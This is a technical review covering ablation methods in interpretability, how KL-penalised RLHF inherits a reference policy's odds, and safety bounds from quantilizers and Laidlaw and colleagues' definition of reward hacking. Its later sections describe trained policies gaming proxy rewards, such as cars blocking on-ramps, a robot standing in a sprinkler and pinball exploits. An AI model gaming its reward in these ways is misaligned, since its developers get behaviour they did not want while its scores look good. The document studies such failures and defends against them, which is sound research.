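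The same distinction explains the table above. When the output is (a − 3)², it is the same whether a is 2 or 4, so deletion adds no loss. The losses of 64 under zero ablation and 1 under mean ablation come entirely from spoofing. When the output is a, no constant can bring the average loss below 1, so deletion accounts for 1 point. Spoofing accounts for the other 9 of the 10 points under zero ablation and 1 of the 2 points under resampling.

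A developer could avoid spoofing by training the model with dropout, which sets random components to zero, so that the model learns to treat zero as "missing". But this produces a different model from the one that needed explaining, and Li and Janson expect dropout to spread each computation over more components, which would make the model harder to interpret.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have performed on a task without the component. They replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average. Let M(X) be the full model's output on input X, M(X, a) its output when the component has the value a, and L the loss. The average loss for a constant a is

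g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

and the optimal constant a\* is the one that minimises g. The average runs over the inputs of the chosen task. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They prove that no other replacement can have a lower average loss if it is independent of the input. Suppose a method draws its replacement A at random, without regard to X. Whenever it happens to draw a particular value a, its average loss is g(a), because the draw reveals nothing about the input. Its overall loss is therefore the average of g(A) over the draws. An average can't be lower than the lowest value it includes, so

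E[g(A)] ≥ g(a\*)

The result covers zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or adding noise to the original value, because those replacements depend on the input. In the second example above, a counterfactual input with the same value of a as the original would give a loss of 0, which is lower than the loss with the best constant.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. The task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They ablated each component in turn and measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the ablated model's. Their counterfactual inputs were the same sentences with other names.

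| Replacement | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof implies that the optimal constant will do at least as well as zero, the mean or resampling, apart from errors in fitting it. The experiment shows how large the gap is. If the excess over the optimal loss is all spoofing, as Li and Janson argue, then spoofing made up almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation for the median component. That share may be smaller in other models, since the grammar study also found the largest difference between zero and mean ablation in GPT-2.

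The rank correlation of 0.907 is separate evidence, because the proof doesn't guarantee it. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard of comparison because the original and the counterfactual share most of their words, which should limit spoofing, but counterfactual ablation isn't known to give the right answer. The two methods also disagree sharply about some components. At the median, the optimal loss is 88.9% of the counterfactual loss, but the mean counterfactual loss is more than eight times the mean optimal loss.

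Optimal ablation has an advantage when counterfactual inputs are hard to construct. Researchers usually copy activations position by position, so the original and counterfactual inputs must line up. "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" don't line up because "not" shifts the words after it by one position, so the activations for "city" would be replaced with those computed for "a".

In a second experiment, Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and used either noise or a fitted constant to disrupt the tokens that name the subject. They then restored some of the original activations to see which ones brought back the answer. The disruption lowered the model's average probability for the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant, which is consistent with noise leaving some information about the subject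 behind.

The constant also gave a sharper picture of where the model retrieves facts. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% at that token. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The experiment had no independent record of where the facts are stored, so we can't tell whether the sharper picture is correct.

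### How far the answer is unique

Li and Janson write that optimal ablation gives the "unique" answer to their question. The lowest achievable loss is a single number, but more than one constant may achieve it, as 2 and 4 do in the first worked example.

That number also depends on which inputs count as the task. Suppose the output is a, and a is 2 in 90% of cases instead of half. The best constant is then 2.2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.36. By this measure the component is almost two thirds less important, although the network is the same. The best constant also depends on the loss function, and would be 2 with absolute error instead of squared error.

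Li and Janson compare the ablated model's output with the full model's, but they acknowledge that other researchers compare it with the correct answers. A component that only introduces mistakes is important on Li and Janson's measure, because removing it changes the output, but a comparison with the correct answers would show that removing it improves the model.

Other questions require other replacements. *Thinking Sparks!* sets attention heads to zero to measure how turning off a group of them completely affects test scores. An engineer who plans to delete those heads needs that result more than the best score a fitted constant could achieve. Someone who wants to know which components distinguish Mary from John needs a counterfactual replacement.

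The choice of inputs can also hide a wrong explanation. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model whose output depends on one of two inputs that are always equal in the chosen dataset. An explanation that credits the wrong input can pass a formal causal test because the inputs never differ in the test. The interventional and conditional versions of the Shapley value differ because of the same ambiguity. A commenter suggested that such an explanation should explicitly state the condition that the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

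Li and Janson themselves raise another concern, that a fitted constant may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would be wasteful.

### When several causes are each sufficient

Mueller is less confident that spare mechanisms are rare. Developers can often remove large parts of a trained network with little loss of performance, which suggests that redundancy is common. This is a problem for tests that change one component at a time. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment, either rock alone would have broken it. Someone who tested this by removing one rock at a time would conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

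The direction of the replacement determines whether a test finds such causes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit whose output is 1 if component A or component B is active. Suppose both are active on the original input and neither is on the counterfactual. Inserting A's counterfactual value into the original run has no effect, because B is still active. Inserting A's original value into the counterfactual run changes the output from 0 to 1. If the circuit instead requires both A and B, only the replacement in the original run has an effect.

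Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap between the two directions. Let Y₁₀ be the output when the component has its original value and the rest of the network runs on the counterfactual input, and define Y₁₁, Y₀₁ and Y₀₀ in the same way. Then

(Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) = (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + interaction

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The left side is the effect of replacing the component in the original run, and the first term on the right is the effect of restoring it in the counterfactual run. In the "or" circuit, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so replacing A has no effect in the original run. In the "and" circuit, the interaction is +1.

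Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the largest possible interaction shrinks as the original and counterfactual activations get closer. They ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads on the indirect object task in both directions. The two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the names in the sentence, and at 0.509 when it used unrelated names. Starting only from the counterfactual run doesn't solve the problem, because heads that work only in combination with others then score near zero.

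Mueller recommends testing in both directions and using varied inputs. Suppose one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either can lead the model to predict a country's name. When a text contains both kinds of term, removing one detector's signal may barely change the prediction. Comparing a text that has only geographical terms with a counterfactual that lacks them would reveal the geographical detector.

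Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown several components in a large language model that were active at once and each fully sufficient. Usually each contributes something measurable. There is better evidence for backup components, which take over when the main one fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the main component still had a visible effect. The backups are easier to miss because they show no effect until a researcher ablates the main component.

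Mueller's other objection concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. Yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect an intermediate step without affecting the model's final output, so Mueller recommends measuring some effects on intermediate steps. In the small language model Pythia 70M, doing this revealed how a feature that continues number sequences is built from features that detect individual numbers and lists of numbers.

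### Interventions that create unfamiliar activations

Almost any replacement inside a network is off-distribution in some sense. Li and Janson note that the values of some neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of another, so changing one alone creates a combination that normal inputs rarely produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that, unless the region of normal activations is a box aligned with the coordinate axes, enough replacements of this kind will produce some points outside it.

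Grant and colleagues call an unfamiliar activation harmless if later layers respond as they would have anyway, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that normal inputs never use. They construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of its three hidden units is active. Normal class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no normal input activates the third. They then add the difference between the two classes' average activations to the activations of a class B input. The network's output changes to A, as a researcher would expect, but for one of the two kinds of class B input, only the third unit is active. The result looks like evidence about how the network recognises class A, although the network never recognises it that way on normal inputs.

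Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the added vector can control the output, the third unit does not undermine it.

One response is to flag replacement activations that are far from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this by measuring their Mahalanobis distance from a sample of ordinary runs, so the check needs its own reference distribution.

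Distance can also fail to identify the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen tested whether distance could separate interventions that relied on a planted pathway from those that didn't, among interventions that produced the expected answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The interventions that relied on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the others.

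Interventions chosen by optimisation were especially likely to use the planted pathways. Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find a direction in the activations that would switch the model's answer when they replaced it. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successful switches relied mainly on a planted pathway, except when the pathways were designed to keep every neuron within its normal range. They did not test optimal ablation, which also uses gradient descent but fits one constant for all inputs to keep the output the same. The result still gives some support to the concern that a fitted constant could use mechanisms that are normally inactive.

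In unmodified models the problem was much rarer. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into the ranges they have on normal inputs with the same answer, and checked whether the intervention's effect largely disappeared. It did in at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, but in about 30% of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B when they kept the optimiser from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. On planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of cases in which neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within range and only the combination was abnormal. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that push neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against those that use unusual combinations of normal values.

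## What a trained model inherits from its reference policy

The target of RLHF training is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

### The optimal policy

For a given prompt, KL-penalised training maximises expected r − β · KL(π ‖ ρ), where ρ is the reference policy. The solution is

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula into an expression for the reward:

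r(y) = β · log[π\*(y) / ρ(y)] + β · log Z

If we put this expression into the quantity that training maximises, ρ cancels and the result is

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum.

The formula also gives the odds between any two answers a and b:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ρ(a) / ρ(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

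When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the odds between the two answers are the same as under the reference policy for every β above zero.

Suppose a model can respond to a mathematics problem with a wrong answer (reward 0), a correct algebraic proof (reward 1) or a correct geometric proof (reward 1).

| β | Wrong answer | Algebraic proof | Geometric proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
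| 1 | 76.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 84.9% | 9.4% |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The algebraic proof is nine times as likely as the geometric one in every row, although both receive the same reward. If the geometric proof had been nine times as likely under the reference policy instead, the last two columns would swap. For the two proofs to become equally likely, the geometric proof's reward would have to be higher by β · log 9, or about 2.2β.

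### Pass/fail rewards

The last row of the table illustrates a general result for pass/fail rewards, which developers often use when a program can check the answer. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing. This is like sampling from the reference policy and discarding every answer that fails. The reference policy alone therefore determines how often each remaining answer appears.

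Without the penalty, all fully correct policies earn the same reward. A model that always produces the same proof scores 1, and so does a model that varies its proofs. Among fully correct policies, the penalty favours the one closest to the reference.

The same β also gives the optimal policy different pass rates under different reference policies. For the optimal policy to pass 90% of the time, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time.

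Models trained on pass/fail rewards often do better on their first attempt but worse when given many, because their answers have become less varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate on few answers when β is low or the correct answers have equal rewards. In the example above, a perfectly trained model would still give the algebraic proof 90% of the time.

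*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, and treats the KL penalty only as opposing it. The formula supports this when rewards differ, because the optimal policy concentrates on the answer with the highest reward as β falls. Among answers with equal rewards, however, any difference in probability under the optimal policy comes from the reference.

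Real networks may also fail to reach the optimal policy. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write sequences of three tokens, where a sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched. The model's choice of each token could depend only on the previous one, so it could not represent the reference policy conditioned on passing. At a β of 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to three of the nine correct sequences, and at 0.1 it gave 97% to one. The odds rule describes the optimal policy, and the model lost the reference's odds because it couldn't reach that policy. Dymetman predicts the same mechanism in large models but does not claim to prove it.

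### Answers that the reference policy never gives

If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, so does π\*, because multiplying zero by any reward term still gives zero. Some of the safety guarantees in the next section depend on this.

Standard language models give every text at least a tiny probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this to prove that the optimal policy can't collapse onto a single answer. The guarantee is weak in practice. At a β of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. An answer with one chance in a trillion under the reference policy would still have only about one chance in 45 million under the optimal policy, even if no other answer received the extra point. Training would probably never sample that answer, so it would never reward it.

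*SAGE* (2026) therefore describes exploration under this penalty as limited to what the reference policy already supports. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) similarly conclude that a method that aims at a reweighted copy of a frozen reference can keep or reweight the reference's existing behaviours but can't add new ones.

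### The implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference in reward:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

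The rearranged formula above expresses each reward in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy. Its last term, β · log Z, is the same for both answers and cancels in the difference. DPO can therefore adjust the policy directly until these probabilities fit people's choices. The trained policy then has an implicit reward:

β · log[π(y) / ρ(y)]

An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy, so the trained policy alone doesn't determine it. Suppose a trained policy gives two answers a probability of 0.2 each. If the reference gave them 0.1 and 0.4, training has doubled the first answer's probability and halved the second's. The first answer's implicit reward is then higher by β · log 4, or about 1.39β. If the reference gave them 0.4 and 0.1, the second answer's reward is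 higher by the same amount. With β equal to 1, the same trained policy implies that 80% of people prefer the first answer under the first reference, but only 20% do under the second.

Anyone who wants to infer a model's learned reward from its probabilities therefore has to name the reference policy as well as β. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the compared answers when it is available, and otherwise a model trained on the preferred answers. Even with a known reference, the data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so the inferred reward can't be used to compare answers to different prompts.

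### The direction of the KL divergence

Researchers call the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ ρ), the reverse KL divergence. The forward version, KL(ρ ‖ π), penalises a model heavily when it stops producing text that the reference policy produces. If the reference gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy under the forward penalty is

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep the reference's odds. Changing the direction wouldn't help the geometric proof.

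The direction of the penalty does affect how quickly low-reward answers disappear as β falls. In the mathematics example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the wrong answer's probability from 76.8% to 0.04% under the reverse penalty, but only from 68.4% to 8.9% under the forward one. The reverse penalty weights each answer by an exponential of its reward divided by β, whereas under the forward penalty the wrong answer's probability shrinks only roughly in proportion to β.

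The direction of the penalty also matters for answers that the reference policy never gives. These answers add nothing to the forward penalty, so the policy that is optimal under it can include them. If the reference always gives a wrong answer with reward 0, and a correct answer would earn reward 1, the forward optimum at a β of 0.2 gives the correct answer 80% of the time, while the reverse optimum never gives it. In practice, training would still have to find the correct answer first.

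GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimal policy in KL-penalised training depends on the reward, the reference and β as well as the direction of the KL. This makes it too simple, they argue, to call reverse KL "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on a few likely outcomes, and forward KL "mass-covering", as textbooks often do. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that forward KL can also concentrate on one strategy. For example, if the reference gives the best strategy a probability of one half and every other strategy earns at least one point less, a β of 0.2 is low enough for the best strategy to receive at least 90% of the probability.

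Experiments don't consistently favour forward or reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results with reverse KL when training a small Qwen model on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but its reference was a modified version of the current policy, which the paper describes as a rough guide and not an ideal to imitate. A strict penalty is less attractive with such a reference, so the better direction may depend on the reference.

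### Several reference policies

A developer who doesn't want to depend on one reference policy can penalise departures from several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution for any number of them. With reverse KL penalties and weights α₁ to αₖ that add up to 1, the optimal policy is the same as with a single reference proportional to

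ρ₁(y)^α₁ · ρ₂(y)^α₂ · … · ρₖ(y)^αₖ

The combined reference is a weighted geometric mean. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues had already derived the case of two references, a model's previous and original versions, in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024). With forward KL penalties, the combined reference is instead the ordinary weighted average.

Suppose one reference policy replies half in English and half in French, and the other replies half in French and half in German. With equal weights, their geometric mean contains only French, because one reference never uses English and the other never uses German. Their ordinary average is 25% English, 50% French and 25% German. Even if each reference used its missing language 1% of the time and split the rest equally between the other two, the geometric mean would still be 78% French. Adding a second reference policy can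 therefore make the model's answers less varied, even when the developer wanted more variety.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard the reference's influence as a bias. They argue that on matters of opinion, a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, the reward model has learned this exactly, and the reference policy suggests coffee 90% of the time. With β equal to 1, the odds of coffee are 9 · (0.4 / 0.6) = 6, so the trained model suggests coffee 86% of the time. When the reference is even more one-sided, the answer it disfavours almost disappears, regardless of how many people prefer it, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They also show that replacing KL with other divergences of the same family doesn't remove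 the bias.

In the drinks example, the reference policy outweighs the majority's preference, whereas a low β exaggerates that preference. If the reference policy suggested tea and coffee equally often and β were 0.1, the trained model would suggest tea 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the overweighting of majority opinions to the KL penalty and proposes splitting the penalty into two parts. One part rewards varied answers and the other rewards agreement with the reference policy, so a developer can set their weights separately.

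Xiao and colleagues first tried to remove the reference policy's influence by rewarding variety alone, which is the same as using a reference that gives every possible text equal probability. Almost all possible texts are gibberish, and the small model OPT-1.3B began to produce it. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, was 2,343.56, compared with about 7 after standard training. For Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, 7.15 compared with 5.48.

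The final method uses the reference policy as a filter. Answers above a certain probability under the reference count as meaningful, and their relative odds depend only on the reward. The usual penalty applies to the rest. This reduced the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. The method is designed to reduce that gap, so these results show that it works as intended but not that people prefer its answers.

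Another weakness of their evidence of collapse is that, as they point out, it may be partly due to length. They compared pairs of sampled answers and found that the reference policy often gave one of the two nearly all the probability. But the probability of a text generally falls with every extra word, so a short answer and a long one that both recommend tea can look like a dominant opinion and a suppressed one.

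Matching people's preferences is not always desirable either. Rafailov and colleagues give the example that a model should not repeat a misconception in half its answers just because half of all people believe it. Xiao and colleagues aim to match preferences only on questions without a single correct answer.

### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued earlier, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, that the reference's influence is the purpose of the penalty. In Bayesian inference, a prior distribution is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Multiplying it by the strength of the evidence and renormalising gives the posterior, the updated belief. The formula for π\* has this form, with ρ as the prior and exp(r / β) as the evidence.

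They support this reading by arguing that, without a penalty, even a perfect reward would lead to a model that produces only the highest-scoring text, or only the few texts that tie for first place. Such uniform output is undesirable even if the text is good. The prior keeps the fluency and variety that the original model learned from its training data. On this view, a developer first decides which distribution the model should have and then looks for a way to approximate it, such as reinforcement learning or discarding unacceptable samples from the original model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

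The odds rule is also less strange from this perspective, because two hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well keep their prior odds under Bayes's rule, just as two answers with equal rewards do under π\*. Whether keeping those odds is a bias depends on what information the prior reflects. A reference policy's strong preference for grammatical text over gibberish is worth keeping, but its preference for coffee over tea may only reflect how often each word appeared in its training data. The filter that Xiao and colleagues use makes roughly this distinction by using the reference policy to determine which text counts as meaningful, but not to rank the meaningful answers.

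The Bayesian reading explains why training needs a prior, but not which model to use as the prior or how much weight to give the reward as evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such choices.

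## Safety guarantees that hold only relative to a reference policy

A reference policy can also serve as a standard of safety. Several theoretical results guarantee that a system will do no worse than its reference, or worse by at most a known factor, even if nobody has listed everything that could go wrong. How much safety this provides depends on how safe the reference is. This literature mostly calls the reference the "base".

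### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to a system that always picks the highest-scoring action. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have nonzero probability under that distribution.

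Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the argument for its safety. Let D(a) be the base's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Actions outside the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. Inside it, the quantilizer divides the base's probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(a) is a cost that the proxy reward leaves out, and c(a) is never negative, then

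Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's.

Suppose a firm's buyers have 100 equally common ways of placing an order, and the proxy reward is the money saved. One way breaks a contract, which costs the firm £10,000 that the proxy doesn't count, so the buyers' expected hidden cost is £100 per order. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten ways that save the most. If the contract-breaking way is among them, the expected hidden cost is £1,000, ten times the buyers' figure. Otherwise it is zero. With a maximiser, the hidden cost is the full £10,000 if breaking the contract saves the most money.

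Taylor also proved that the quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy reward of any strategy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. A strategy that exceeds this limit on some action has a worse guarantee, because all the hidden cost might lie on that action. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* regards the optimality result as the important part of Taylor's work, since RLHF also keeps a model close to a safe policy. The result is useful when people can easily specify a safe policy but know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. KL-penalised training has no such fixed limit, because it multiplies the base's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so the largest multiple depends on the rewards.

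### What the base has to be

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, so the bound gives little protection if the base is dangerous. If the base is human behavior and people cause a disaster in 1% of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time without violating the bound.

The base has to take useful actions fairly often and dangerous ones very rarely. A base that types random characters does almost no harm, but it almost never writes a useful plan. If one text in a trillion is useful, q has to be about a trillionth, and the bound then allows a trillion times the base's expected harm. The bound also holds only if an action does the same harm whoever takes it. A share sale that is harmless when one trader makes it could crash a market when thousands of copies of a program make it at once.

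*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains a version of this trade-off for an agent that receives false reward readings in some states. The agent spreads its time evenly over the states with an observed reward of at least δ. Its average true reward is at least δ times the share of those states with correct readings. If δ is 0.8 and 10 of 100 such states have false readings, the guarantee is 0.72. If raising δ to 0.95 leaves only 12 states, including all 10 with false readings, the guarantee falls to about 0.16.

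Hidden benefits can also mask hidden costs in the base's average. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. The average is zero, which looks safe, but a quantilizer might select only from the harmful half. Carey extends Taylor's bound to cases where hidden benefits have an upper limit, but the guarantee weakens as that limit rises. If hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If costs are limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The forum post *When to use quantilization* treats the case where both are unlimited as the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, since an action's distant consequences can be enormous in either direction.

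The bound also applies only to a single decision. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor 1/q compounds. After six decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can be up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Carey avoids this by treating a whole strategy as one action, but the demonstrations must then include whole strategies good enough to copy.

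Carey tested quantilizers on three games with proxy rewards that are easy to exploit. In Video Pinball, for example, a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that Carey's true reward penalised. Maximisers exploited the proxy in all three games and earned lower true rewards than the quantilizers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation at moving a hopping robot forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the guarantee applies. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks trained on between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations.

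### Reward hacking as a comparison with the base

A quantilizer needs no particular relation between the proxy and what the designer wants, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur when the base policy runs. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

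In one simulation, self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible. Maximising the negative of the true reward would also produce terrible behaviour, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy. The threshold is the true reward the base policy earns, because a designer whose trained policy earns less would have done better to use the base policy.

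Both parts of the definition depend on the base. A policy with a true reward of 5 has hacked its proxy relative to a base that scores 7, but not relative to one that scores 3. Changing the base can also change whether the reward counts as a proxy. Suppose driving at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 km/h has a true reward of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 5 respectively, and training a car to maximize speed makes it always drive at 80.

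| Speeds the base uses equally often | Base's true reward | Correlation of speed with true reward | Is driving at 80 reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 3 | +1 | no |
| 60 and 70 | 7 | +1 | yes |
| 70 and 80 | 6.5 | −1 | no, because speed isn't a proxy |

In the last row, the trained car does worse than the base, but the definition doesn't count this as hacking. A developer with a poor base can truthfully report that a model did not hack its reward, even though it would count as hacking relative to a better base. A claim that a model did or didn't hack its reward is therefore incomplete without the base and that base's true reward.

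### The bound on true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy can't hack its proxy if it gains enough proxy reward without moving too far from the base. They measure the move between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the share of time that the policy spends in each combination of a situation and an action, with later steps usually counting for less. The distance is the chi-squared divergence:

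χ² = Σ (μ_policy − μ_base)² / μ_base

Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base. If gains over the base are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, also under the base, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof splits the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base to the new policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come with a gain in true reward.

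With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the proxy gain is only 0.5, the bound is −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the base. If r is 0.4, even a proxy gain of 0.9 doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the bound is slightly below zero.

The χ² divergence in the formula is sensitive to behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose a policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where the base spends 1%. If the other shares shrink in proportion, χ² is 0.82 and the KL divergence is 0.14. If the base spends only 0.1% of its time there, χ² rises twelvefold to 9.8, while the KL divergence rises only to 0.37. If the base never enters the situation, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy can raise the bound above zero, so they rely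 on experiments to show that the method can improve on a base policy.

The usual RLHF penalty compares the probabilities of a policy's actions in each situation with those of the reference policy. It doesn't compare how much time the two policies spend in each situation, so small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family based only on actions, including KL, can rule out such failures in general. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalizing differences in actions is equivalent to penalizing differences in time spent in each situation, because nothing the model writes affects which prompt it gets. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the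 two penalties to diverge once developers trained models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

They compared the penalties in five settings, including the traffic and insulin simulations described above. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy ignored the political damage caused by lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. In the RLHF test, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one served as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

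| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
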